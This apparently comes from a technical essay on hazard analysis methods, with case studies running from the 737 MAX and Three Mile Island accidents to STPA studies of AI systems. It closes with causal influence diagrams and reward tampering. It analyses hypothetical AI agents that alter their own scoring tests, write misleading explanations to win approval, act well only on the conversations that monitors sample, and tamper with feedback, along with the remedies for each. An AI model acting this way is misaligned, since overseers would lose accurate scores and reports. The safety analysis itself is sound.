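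*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024) describes an outage caused by a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for a service when the service seems not to need them. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new limit below what the service needed. Engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could stop a bad change, but no message about the pending change reached anyone, and the cut caused a major outage when it took effect.

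The program followed its rules correctly throughout. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to those rules and much less to the calculation that supplied the figure. Google's staff say they have since analysed some of the company's most complex systems, taking a few engineer-weeks for each, and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. They don't report how many outages later hit the systems they had analysed, which would better show what STPA misses.

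Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a control structure with only four boxes, from which the team immediately saw that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. Teaching people to do this has been harder. About half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop turned up, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. This admission is probably reliable, because Holthaus and the USENIX article both advocate the method.

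### Three accidents with misleading feedback

At Google, a program received the false information. In three well-known accidents, false information also misled people, and official investigators examined the assumptions made in earlier safety work.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's hazard assessment had included unintended activation of MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice the movement and counter it, and had tested this in a simulator. But the tests reproduced only the movement, not a false sensor reading that would cause it, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column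 or the airspeed and altitude warnings that such a reading could also set off.

Boeing had listed the hazard and relied on pilots to correct it, but one bad sensor could both create the hazard and distract the pilots. A longer list of hazards would not have helped unless someone had also checked whether the safeguard depended on the same sensor reading.

At BP's refinery in Texas City in March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The level instrument showed less than 3 metres and falling when the liquid was nearly 50 metres deep, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid passed through the relief valves into a drum, erupted from the drum's stack and ignited, killing 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that HAZOP studies of the unit had not identified this route. The guide words were probably adequate, because "more"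 applied to a liquid level is an obvious deviation, but the studies did not trace that deviation to its consequences.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the command to close, and operators took this to mean it had closed. Other readings suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the industry and its regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks and assumed that a plant able to survive them could also cope with smaller leaks. Smaller leaks develop slowly, and their outcome depends much more on what operators believe is happening.

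An analyst using STPA would ask what the operators needed to know about the valve, and might well notice that the light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. That argument is easy to make for any method once the cause is known. Still, these accidents are a reason to check each safeguard's sources of information as carefully as the part it protects.

### Estimating the hazards that everyone missed

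Accident records are a biased measure of how well hazard analysis works, because they leave out the accidents that methods such as HAZOP prevented. Counting the hazards a team found doesn't show how well its analysis worked either, because the number it missed is unknown.

Caseley and colleagues borrowed a technique from biologists, who estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards and $m$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

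$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

By the end of the defence project's assessment phase, the two contractors had found 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total is about 47, so each contractor had found roughly 86 percent of them. Together they had found 46, which suggests that only one was missing.

The formula gives a less reassuring result for the study of automatic braking, where it suggests that both analysts missed about eight hazards. After merging the FMEA entries that matched the same STPA hazard, there are 22 hazards from STPA and 19 from FMEA, with 11 in common, which gives an estimated total of 38. The two analysts found 30 between them.

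The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. The contractors worked to the same safety standard with similar checklists, so the estimate would not count hazards outside both checklists. But if two methods are good at finding different kinds of hazard, they will share fewer findings and the estimate may be too high.

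Caseley and colleagues also describe earlier work by Suokas, who compared hazard lists with accident reports and found that HAZOP had identified 71 percent of the hazards in the reports. This comparison comes closer to a true measure of success, but it can miss hazards because a system may go out of service before all of them have caused accidents. Suokas also found that in one case the most experienced analyst identified the fewest hazards.

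*Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, a thesis from Dalhousie University, found that researchers do not commonly validate their hazard analyses and that practitioners have little guidance on how to do so. The thesis proposes 15 tests for an STPA study. STPA experts who commented on the tests liked the clear guidance, but the tests still need to be tried in practice.

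### Trials with a component that learns

None of these trials involved a component that learns to mislead. Google's program acted on a false figure, but the software that supplied the figure gained nothing from the error.

In a trial with the example agent, the set of hazards would change while people were looking for them. Developers who spot one form of cheating can penalise it, and training will then tend to leave the forms they can't see. Two teams relying on the same checks might find nearly the same hazards, and the formula would then estimate that they had missed almost none, even as undetected cheating became more common.

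Such a trial would at least be quick, because an agent can work through thousands of tickets in days, whereas Suokas had to rely on accident reports. Before training, two teams could use different methods to list hazards in the agent's reward and observation channels. The developers could then train the agent, have engineers inspect a random sample of its rewarded changes, and compare any cheating they found with the two lists. The engineers would miss some cheating too, so they would need information that the agent could not alter.

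## What STPA studies of AI systems have found

Researchers have applied STPA to AI systems ranging from a simple statistical model in a hospital to a coding agent. Rismani and colleagues analysed three systems in medicine and art. Barrett and colleagues built a general table of the ways people could lose control of an AI system and tried it on a hypothetical chat monitor. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to a drone trained by reinforcement learning. Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally.

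| Study | System | Model drawn | Main output | Place of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Insulin dosing, infection warnings, image generation | Nine control diagrams, three per system | Guidelines for using STPA on AI | The developer designs it |
| Barrett and colleagues | An AI agent that looks for bomb threats in chats | People controlling a process that contains the AI | A reusable table of causes | People may misunderstand what it measures |
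| Senczyszyn and colleagues | A simulated delivery drone | Three phases of a flight | Four unsafe control actions and a wind limit | The developer changes it as a remedy |
| Carlucci and colleagues | A coding agent | Safety staff, an engineer, the agent and the codebase | 22 unsafe control actions and 35 types of loss scenario | None |

None of these studies compared its list of hazards with what went wrong when people used the system. According to Barrett and colleagues, Mylius found in 2025 that STPA can identify causes in an AI system that an unstructured search may miss. This is some evidence for following a fixed procedure, but not for choosing STPA over HAZOP, which is also a fixed procedure.

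### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

The insulin system is an artificial pancreas that researchers in Canada are developing. A monitor measures the patient's glucose, a learning agent chooses the dose and its timing, and a pump delivers the insulin without human approval. Rismani and colleagues drew separate diagrams for running the device, designing the agent and caring for the patient.

The analysis of the running device found 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios. In three of the scenarios, the agent receives corrupted observations because the glucose monitor gives wrong readings, breaks, or takes readings at the wrong rate. A fourth is a badly designed reward function. The design diagram leads to a more specific version of this scenario, in which the reward favours a quick drop in glucose over the patient's long-term health. The agent doesn't tamper with anything in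 these scenarios.

The monitor and the reward design appear in different diagrams, which makes it easy to miss a fault that affects both. Suppose the reward depends on the monitor's readings and the monitor reads 3 millimoles per litre too high. A patient at a healthy 5.5 appears to be at 8.5, so the agent gives insulin until the reading is 5.5. The patient is then at a dangerously low 2.5, but the agent earns a good score. Rismani and colleagues point out that shared control actions and feedback connect their diagrams, so an analyst can follow a hazard from one to the next. In this case the analyst would also need to know what data the reward uses.

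In their hospital example, a test score could mislead developers even though every measurement is correct. The model is meant to warn of a dangerous infection in premature babies before doctors suspect it. One hazard is that its training data may include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected the infection. The model could then do well in testing by detecting the doctor's suspicion, and be of little use as an early warning. The model has no reward in the reinforcement-learning sense, but developers would use its test score to decide whether to keep it.

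Barrett and colleagues describe this kind of mistake in general terms. The people in charge believe that an AI system has learned to pursue X, but its reward function measures X′, and their tests can't distinguish the two. For the example agent, X is resolving tickets, and X′ is passing tests and winning approval.

### A drone whose sensor also scores it

A conventional drone has separate programs for finding its position, planning a route and driving its motors, and an analyst can draw each one as a controller. A drone trained by reinforcement learning may have a single neural network that turns observations directly into actions, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the flight into three phases instead: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They wrote four unsafe control actions for the obstacle avoidance phase, one for each form of unsafe control action in STPA, and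 looked for them in simulated flights.

The drone trained for 20 million time steps, then flew past a tree 20 times in each condition. It succeeded every time in still air, although it sometimes came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres. The success rate was 95 percent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues mostly blame steering that was too weak or too strong, and they conclude that the drone is safe in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. That conclusion is hard to accept on 20 flights, because 19 successes would not be surprising even if the true success rate were about 80 percent.

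For wider use, they propose training the drone in gradually stronger winds and adding a reward penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they don't report how well the retrained drone flew. Using hazard analysis to improve a reward is sensible, but it assumes that the reward process will measure the new penalty correctly.

The formula they used to score obstacle avoidance shows why that matters. It takes the distance from the drone's own LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

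$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{threshold}} - d_{\text{LiDAR}}}{d_{\text{threshold}}}$$

If the threshold, or minimum permitted distance, is 0.25 metres, a drone 0.10 metres from a branch gets a penalty of −3. If the LiDAR wrongly reads 0.20 metres, the penalty is only −1. The false reading also makes the drone overestimate how much room it has, just as a false test result misleads both the example agent and its trainer.

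The method includes tests with faulty sensors, though the published results cover only wind and obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest adding random noise to sensor readings, blocking up to half the field of view, and delaying the data by up to five frames. These tests would measure how well a trained drone copes with bad observations, but not whether training on a faulty score changes how it flies.

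A drone can exploit a blind spot in its sensor by steering towards it. If the LiDAR tends to miss thin branches and the training penalty uses its readings, a drone that flies close to thin branches will score better than one that keeps a safe distance from everything. Random noise is unlikely to have this effect, because errors that average zero leave the average penalty unchanged except near the threshold where the penalty stops. Senczyszyn and colleagues allow for a reward function that leaves something out, but not for one that receives false data.

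### When the AI misleads the people watching it

The table by Barrett and colleagues sorts causes by where they occur in the control loop: the controller, the actuator that carries out its commands, the controlled process and the sensor. The controllers are people, and the AI is part of the controlled process. The sensor is therefore whatever people use to check on the AI, not the AI's own source of information. In the example agent, the sensor would correspond to the user's approval or the test results that reach the developers.

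The sensor entries include the usual faults, such as missing, incorrect or late feedback. They also include one specific to AI, in which the system gives the sensor false information, with deception listed as the cause. Barrett and colleagues discuss this fault mainly under the controlled process, because the false information starts there. A more reliable sensor would therefore not solve the problem.

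One worked example concerns an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. Staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario, the agent can predict which conversations they will sample and handles only those properly. In another, it alters the text of a conversation so that its decision looks right.

The first scenario is harder to detect because every record is accurate. Suppose staff sample 5 percent of conversations, and the agent makes no errors on those but mishandles 10 percent of the rest. The staff see an error rate of zero, while the true rate is 9.5 percent. If they sample 20 percent, they still see zero, and the true rate falls only to 8 percent. Choosing the sample unpredictably, after the agent has finished, would help much more than enlarging it. The agency also compares the agent's flags with news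 of bomb threats from other sources. The agent may be unable to alter that news, but the news could arrive too late to prevent an explosion.

Barrett and colleagues attribute the agent's behaviour to goals of its own and a wish to avoid scrutiny. The example agent needs neither, since training could favour misleading explanations simply because users approve them. The table doesn't cover this possibility. It covers only systems in operation and excludes those that modify their own training, contain several AI agents, or lack a single controller. It includes learning during use only as a reason why people's understanding of the AI may become out of date.

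These limits matter for an agent that keeps training on live work, because it is still being developed while it operates. When the example agent edits the settings of the tests that score it, it also changes part of its own training process. The table therefore does not cover the clearest case of reward tampering.

### A hazard with no training loop

Carlucci and colleagues studied the system most like the example agent. They used public documents to describe a typical AI developer and gave it realistic safeguards, including human code review, restricted permissions and automated monitoring. In their control structure, a safety team and a software engineer control the agent, and the agent controls the company's codebase.

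One of the study's eight hazards is that the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data. The study derives three constraints from this hazard. People must create and maintain the criteria, tools and data independently of the system. If the system influences them anyway, the company must detect this and stop using the affected material. If the company has already based safety decisions on that material, it must discard the conclusions and evaluate the system again.

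The example agent's design breaks the first constraint because its tests are in a repository it can edit. The third constraint is a useful addition to the agent's earlier STPA analysis, which required developers to find a wrongly rewarded change and undo its effect. If the agent altered a test in March, every later score that used the test is in doubt, including scores for correct changes.

The rest of the analysis adds little about this hazard. Only one of the 22 unsafe control actions leads to it: the agent writes code with security flaws, hidden access or other harmful content. The only explanation listed for that action is that a controller trusts a process too much because it has worked well before. The analysis includes no scenario in which the agent weakens a test because weaker tests have earned it higher scores.

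The diagram makes that omission likely. In it, people can give the agent instructions, change its permissions, replace its output or shut it down, but nobody trains it. The hazard mentions training data, yet no controller in the diagram uses any. The list also contains no action that goes on for too long, such as rewarding a bad habit through many updates. Carlucci and colleagues call their work exploratory and focus mostly on a different hazard, safeguards that don't match the agent's abilities, so the omission reflects their chosen scope more than a limit of STPA.

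They covered false feedback more thoroughly. Nine of their 35 types of loss scenario concern information that reaches a controller, and all nine have a counterpart in the example agent.

| Problem with the feedback | Whose unsafe actions it explains | Counterpart in the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or delayed | People's and the agent's | The user withdraws an approval after the update |
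| Actively misleading | People's | The agent's explanation hides an error |
| From the wrong source or context | People's and the agent's | A saved note describes another version of the software |
| Measures the wrong thing | People's and the agent's | The tests pass, but the ticket is unresolved |
| A monitoring program fails | People's | A check for cheating misses an edit to the tests |
| Hidden among too much data | People's | One false pass is among thousands of results |
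| Absent from the normal view | People's | The record shows an edit to the test settings, but the score doesn't |
| Out of date | People's and the agent's | The test runner reuses an old result |
| Ambiguous or partial | People's and the agent's | A failed test could mean bad code or a bad test |

The second row has a gap because Carlucci and colleagues use fabricated feedback to explain only people's mistakes. For the agent's mistakes, the closest type is information that was accurate elsewhere but doesn't apply to the current task. That type covers an old note, but not a web page written to deceive the agent. It also wouldn't cover the memory-planting prompts that Microsoft's researchers found.

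### How ordinary work weakens a check

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel described in a 2012 book. Analysts use STPA to find unsafe commands and FRAM to find problems that can build up even when everyone does their job acceptably. In FRAM, the analyst divides the work into functions, such as writing code or reviewing it. Each function has up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst then links each output to the functions that use it and asks what happens if several functions vary a little at once.

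One pattern in the six-function model of the coding agent is a loop through the codebase. The agent writes code and tests, an engineer submits them, reviewers accept them, and the agent reads them before its next task. Over months, agent-written code becomes the standard for judging later code. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should catch it may come to contain the same bias.

Suppose the example agent wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. It writes a date converter that accepts 29 February 1900 and a test that requires it to, and a reviewer approves both. A later agent that fixes the converter will fail the test and lose a point it would have kept by leaving the error alone. The false belief first corrupted an observation, because the agent reads the test as a fact about the software, and has now corrupted the reward too. Each round of training makes the error harder to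 remove.

The pattern described by Carlucci and colleagues doesn't depend on training, so it could affect a company that never retrains its agent. It is also hard to see in a HAZOP row or a single unsafe control action because no step is clearly wrong on its own. A reviewer might reasonably accept the test, particularly if the ticket had no mention of 1900.

Another pattern is that reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and so tend to check whether the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that time pressure is not the only cause and that careful reviewers are affected too. This supports the earlier point that asking users of the example agent to take more care would probably do little. Reviewers could instead write down what the change ought to do before they read the explanation.

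The other two patterns involve safeguards that no longer fit the agent. In one, staff gradually relax permissions, monitoring rules and review requirements, each for a sensible reason, until several safeguards miss the same problems. In the other, a new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.

There is no direct evidence yet of how common these patterns are. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how work is supposed to happen. They dropped two other patterns, one because the safeguards they assumed made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Excluding those two makes the remaining four more credible, although only a developer's own records could confirm them.

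FRAM also assumes that the performance of people and machines varies because they are doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues state that the method does not assume deliberate optimisation against the controls, and that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would break the assumption. Training can also break it without deliberate evasion, because explanations that win approval become more common and the variation is no longer random.

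### Reasons for setting aside fault trees and HAZOP

Carlucci and colleagues decided against two older methods, fault trees and HAZOP. They argue that fault trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts, miss dangerous interactions, and need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They say HAZOP assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent and does not suit adversarial dynamics. They also rejected numerical risk estimates because no catastrophic loss of control has happened from which to calculate a rate, and there is no established way to break such an event into steps.

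Some of these reasons apply more strongly to loss of control in general than to corrupted channels. "People have gradually lost control of the codebase" would be a poor top event for a fault tree because nobody could say exactly when it happened. "Full reward is recorded for an unresolved ticket" is precise, and the earlier tree for it included tests that work as written but miss the error. Gradually relaxing several safeguards for the same reason is also close to what fault-tree analysts call a common cause.

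The objection to HAZOP is partly right, since a team that writes down the wrong intent can overlook a misspecified reward. But a lack of adversarial dynamics is an odd reason to prefer FRAM, which Carlucci and colleagues say has the same limitation. They did not try a fault tree or HAZOP on their coding agent, so they explain their choice of methods but do not show that the rejected ones would have found less.

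### Language models as analysts

Even a small control structure produces many scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model write loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, in each of the four places where the problem could arise. The model wrote about 250 scenarios, which they say were independently verified. These were too detailed to be useful, so a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 general types.

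The grouping may have removed some of the most relevant material. Before grouping, each unsafe control action had an average of eleven scenarios. Afterward, only one scenario type remained for the harmful-code action, the only action linked to the agent influencing its own evaluation. The original scenarios may have included a more convincing explanation than misplaced trust. It would be safer to keep the full list and search it for particular hazards, using the groups only as an index.

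Shared blind spots are another risk. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may overlook the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. The warning also applies when a language model analyses the hazards of a similar model. They acknowledge that the model's help can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the results candidates rather than a complete list. People checking 250 suggestions can remove the bad ones fairly easily, but checking them doesn't reveal which scenarios are missing.

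Reinforcement learning can also help search for loss scenarios. Senczyszyn and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Chang, Kwon and Kwon that does this for conventional systems. An agent rewarded for reaching a hazard might find routes to it that a language model would miss, provided the simulation includes them.

### What AI developers disclose

Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming developed in a 2015 thesis at MIT. Engineers use STECA before a detailed design exists. They start from a concept of operations, a document describing who will control what and how, and look for incomplete control loops, missing responsibilities and poor coordination between controllers.

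AI developers don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic company. They drew on legislation and on the safety frameworks and model reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then listed the requirements the combined account had to meet to make sense, and checked them against research, journalism and whistleblower reports. If the evidence couldn't settle whether a requirement was met, they treated it as something developers should disclose.

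The public documents describe day-to-day monitoring in some detail. OpenAI reported that an AI monitor covers about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, that review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, and that around 1,000 moderately serious cases had been escalated over five months. Anthropic reported that people review roughly 30 summaries a week and that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

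The documents give much less detail about who is responsible for the rules. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. They found no named person or team responsible for managing the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing a model, or reporting incidents to regulators. One officer could approve a temporary deployment before a full audit, but the documents identified nobody with the power to scale a deployment back. The companies may well have people in these roles without naming them in the documents.

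This account barely covers rewards. It mentions that agents run in restricted environments during reinforcement learning, and that a company may update its training after an incident. None of the 21 control relationships it lists involves anyone setting the agent's training scores or checking whether they are accurate.

Carlucci and colleagues also don't cite a fault tree, HAZOP or STPA study by any of the three developers. The companies may not carry out such studies, or they may keep them private. The record refers to risk pathways that a developer had defined for itself, which is a start on a hazard analysis, but the developer had not yet evaluated the controls on its most autonomous agents against those pathways.

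California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators also ask for regular figures on how well controls work, such as the delay between an alert and a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Sensitive details would go only to an auditor. These figures would help regulators judge whether people can keep up with an agent's work, but not whether its rewards are accurate. For reward accuracy, a developer could report how many rewarded changes its engineers had rechecked and how many of those did not work.

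## Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to tamper

STPA has no step for asking whether an agent would gain from false feedback, and causal influence diagrams supply one. They adapt the influence diagrams that decision analysts use to help people make good choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead uses them to model a choice that an AI system faces and work out what the system would do if it maximised its objective.

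### Nodes and links

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. A chance node, drawn as a circle, is anything the agent doesn't choose directly, such as whether a ticket is resolved. (*Agent Incentives* calls these structure nodes.) A decision node, drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is a quantity the agent maximises, and no arrows leave it. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum.

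An arrow into a chance or utility node is a causal link, meaning the first node affects the second. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent knows the first node's value when it decides.

Suppose the example agent has one ticket and two options. It can work honestly, or it can alter the tests so that the failing ones don't run. Its diagram has nine nodes:

| Node | Type | Arrows come from |
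|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the ticket | Chance | None |
| Text of the ticket | Chance | Difficulty |
| What the agent does | Decision | Text of the ticket (information link) |
| Test files used for scoring | Chance | What the agent does |
| True resolution | Chance | What the agent does, difficulty |
| Explanation | Chance | What the agent does |
| Recorded test result | Chance | Test files, true resolution |
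| User's approval | Chance | Explanation, true resolution |
| Reward | Utility | Recorded test result, user's approval |

Nobody measures the true resolution, so no arrow runs directly from it to the reward. It affects the reward only through the test result and the approval.

### The incentive to control a variable

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if its choice affects its utility by way of $X$. To test for one, imagine that the agent acts on its best policy, but $X$ takes the value that some other decision $d$ would have given it. Everything else stays as the agent's actual decision made it. The incentive exists if this changes the expected utility under every optimal policy $\pi^*$:

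$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had under decision $d$, and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent has observed.

An analyst can check whether such an incentive is possible without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path, meaning a route that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node:

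$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

One half of the proof is simple. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, the agent can't change $X$, and if none leads from $X$ to utility, changing $X$ doesn't affect utility. The other half gives a way to choose numbers, for any diagram with a path from the decision through $X$ to utility, so that the incentive exists. The diagram alone can therefore rule the incentive out, but it can't establish that the incentive exists for a particular set of numbers.

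In the example agent's diagram, five chance nodes lie on such a path: the test files, the true resolution, the explanation, the recorded result and the approval. The developers want the agent to influence the true resolution and would rather it left the test files alone, but the criterion doesn't distinguish between the two, so someone still has to specify which routes to the reward are acceptable.

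The ticket's difficulty is not on the list because the agent can't change it. Difficulty does have what *Agent Incentives* calls value of control, since the agent would do better with easier tickets. If the developers let the agent pick its own tickets, the diagram would need an arrow from the decision to the difficulty, and the agent could then have an incentive to pick easy ones.

### Putting numbers on the paths

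Suppose honest work passes the tests with probability 0.7 and wins approval with probability 0.8. Altering the tests guarantees a pass, but the user sometimes notices that the software still doesn't work, so the probability of approval falls to 0.6. These figures are invented. With 1 point for a pass and 0.5 for approval, the expected rewards are

$$\text{honest: } 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.1 \qquad \text{altering: } 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$$

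An agent that maximises its reward will alter the tests. We can check for a control incentive on the test files by keeping the agent's decision but restoring the files to the state in which honest work would have left them. The unfinished change now fails, and the agent earns only the 0.3 that it expects from approval. Restoring the files lowers its reward by one point, so the agent has a control incentive on them.

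One repair is to have the grader use its own copy of the tests, which removes the arrow from the decision to the scoring files. By the same calculation, altering the tests is then worth 0.3, compared with 1.1 for honest work.

The developers could instead have a reviewer reject bad changes. But if a rejection lowers the reward, the reviewer's verdict also lies on a path from the agent's decision to the reward, and the agent may gain by influencing the reviewer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a control incentive on a person's decision.

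On easy tickets, the agent might leave the tests alone even with the original grader. If honest work passes with probability 0.95, it is worth 1.35, more than the 1.3 from altering the tests. The formal incentive to alter the files remains, because honest work scored with altered files would earn 1.4. The agent leaves the tests alone only because altering them means giving up the honest work and some approval with it. A real agent might do both and earn the 1.4. The incentive disappears only if honest work is certain to pass.

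A path in the diagram doesn't guarantee an incentive, and an agent with an incentive may not act on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over a variable, from an intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. The two have the same graphical criteria, so an analyst can't tell from the arrows alone which one is present.

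Nor do the arrows show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. With the original grader, suppose the developers raise the reward for approval from 0.5 to $w$. Altering the tests pays better as long as

$$1 + 0.6w > 0.7 + 0.8w$$

which holds for any $w$ below 1.5. Above that, honest work wins. But the agent would then have at least three times as much to gain from a persuasive explanation, and the diagram would look exactly the same.

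### What the agent would gain by knowing more

Information links also help identify which variables the agent would benefit from observing before it decides. An observation is material if removing its information link lowers the best expected utility the agent can reach. A variable has value of information if it would be material once an information link to the decision was added. This second definition covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect, since otherwise the added link would create a loop.

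The graphical criterion uses d-separation, a standard test of whether a graph allows two variables to be statistically related once certain others are known. Add a link from $X$ to the decision $D$. Value of information is possible exactly when $X$ is not d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes:

$$X \not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

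The ticket's difficulty meets this condition, because it affects whether honest work will pass. Suppose the agent could tell in advance whether it would, and that the chance of approval for honest work is 0.8 either way. On 70 percent of tickets honest work would pass and earn 1.4, so the agent works honestly. On the other 30 percent honest work would earn only 0.4, so the agent alters the tests and earns 1.3. The average is

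$$0.7 \times 1.4 + 0.3 \times 1.3 = 1.37$$

Without the information the agent earns 1.3, so the information is worth 0.07. It also lets the agent tamper only on hard tickets, where developers would find the cheating harder to spot. An agent that can't judge difficulty alters the tests on every ticket, which the developers would soon notice. If the grader has its own copy of the tests, the information is worth nothing, because honest work earns more on both easy and hard tickets.

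### Three forms of reward tampering

In the 2019 version of their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams to divide tampering into three forms. Each form is a path from the agent's action to its reward, and its remedy removes that path.

| Form | What the agent changes | Case from the example agent | Design principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-function tampering | The program that computes the reward | It alters the test configuration | Score plans with the current reward function |
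| Feedback tampering | The data that trains the reward function | It misleads users whose ratings train a reward model | Stop the agent from gaining by steering the feedback |
| Input tampering | The information that the reward function receives | Its code prints a line that looks like a pass | Base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world |

Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get round most locks and encryption, so they try to remove its motive to tamper. They illustrate the problem with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. It earns 1 point for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. Two squares store these values, and stepping on a square flips the sign of its value. An ordinary reward maximiser steps on the rock square, which makes each rock worth 1 point, then fills the goal area with rocks and diamonds.

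In **current-reward-function optimisation**, the agent predicts each plan's outcome and scores it with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Flipping the rock square then gains nothing, because the current function still penalises rocks. For the example agent, altering the tests would score 0.3 by the existing tests, the same as with a separate copy.

The agent must be able to evaluate the reward function on situations it has only imagined. Learning to predict rewards from experience isn't a substitute, because an agent that stepped on the squares by accident a few times would learn that tampering leads to high reward and would plan to tamper.

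The designers have to decide whether the agent should consider how a change to its reward function would affect its later behaviour. If it does, it will protect its reward function from accidental changes, but also from its developers' corrections. If it doesn't, it has no reason to resist correction, but it will walk across the squares that change its reward function whenever they are on the shortest route. The example agent's developers will often need to repair bad tests, so the second design suits them better, provided that something else protects the tests.

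The example agent, however, is a language model whose weights are updated using recorded scores, not a planner that consults its reward function. The nearest equivalent is probably to score every ticket with the tests as they stood before the agent started work, plus any that the developers add themselves.

**Protecting feedback.** When a user's approval is the reward, the user is in effect part of the reward function, and a misleading explanation is input tampering. If the developers instead use approvals to train a reward model, a program that predicts what users want, the same explanation is feedback tampering. In the grid version, an agent can ask an expert, who gives correct feedback, or a fool, who is happy with anything, and it usually earns more reward by asking the fool.

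One remedy is for the agent to plan as though later feedback won't change its goal, so that it has no reason to seek out the fool or avoid the expert. A second makes the reward depend on what the user really wants, with feedback serving only as evidence. An agent that reasons correctly about evidence can't expect to shift its own estimate in a direction it has chosen in advance. If $\Theta_*$ stands for the user's true preferences, then under any policy $\pi$

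$$\mathbb{E}[\,P(\Theta_* \mid \text{feedback}) \mid \pi\,] = P(\Theta_*)$$

Someone has to specify how reliable the feedback is in each situation, which is difficult. Suppose half of all changes work, and users approve 80 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest. An approval then raises the probability that a change works only from 0.5 to 0.57. A designer who wrongly assumes that users approve just 10 percent of bad changes would calculate a probability of 0.89. Similar reasoning applies to whether a ticket is resolved.

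The third remedy scores the agent by the feedback the user would have given if a policy known to be safe had been acting. *Agent Incentives* describes a similar remedy for a recommender that can earn clicks by making its users' opinions more extreme. The recommender's designers could instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions. For the example agent, the developers could predict whether users would approve the change if they had never read the explanation. That would remove the explanation's effect on the reward, as long as the prediction was based on users who hadn't read it.

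**Basing rewards on beliefs.** In the third version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds in front of the camera that its reward function uses. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) formalizes this kind of problem. In its notation, $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of observation $o$ when the agent takes action $a$ and state $s'$ follows. If the reward depends on $o$, and $a$ affects $o$ other than through $s'$, the agent can manipulate its reward without improving the state.

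Hibbard's 2012 remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. An agent that plans to fake a diamond knows that the diamond will be fake, so the plan earns no reward for a real one. The plan must be scored with the agent's present beliefs about the future, because otherwise the agent could gain by deceiving itself.

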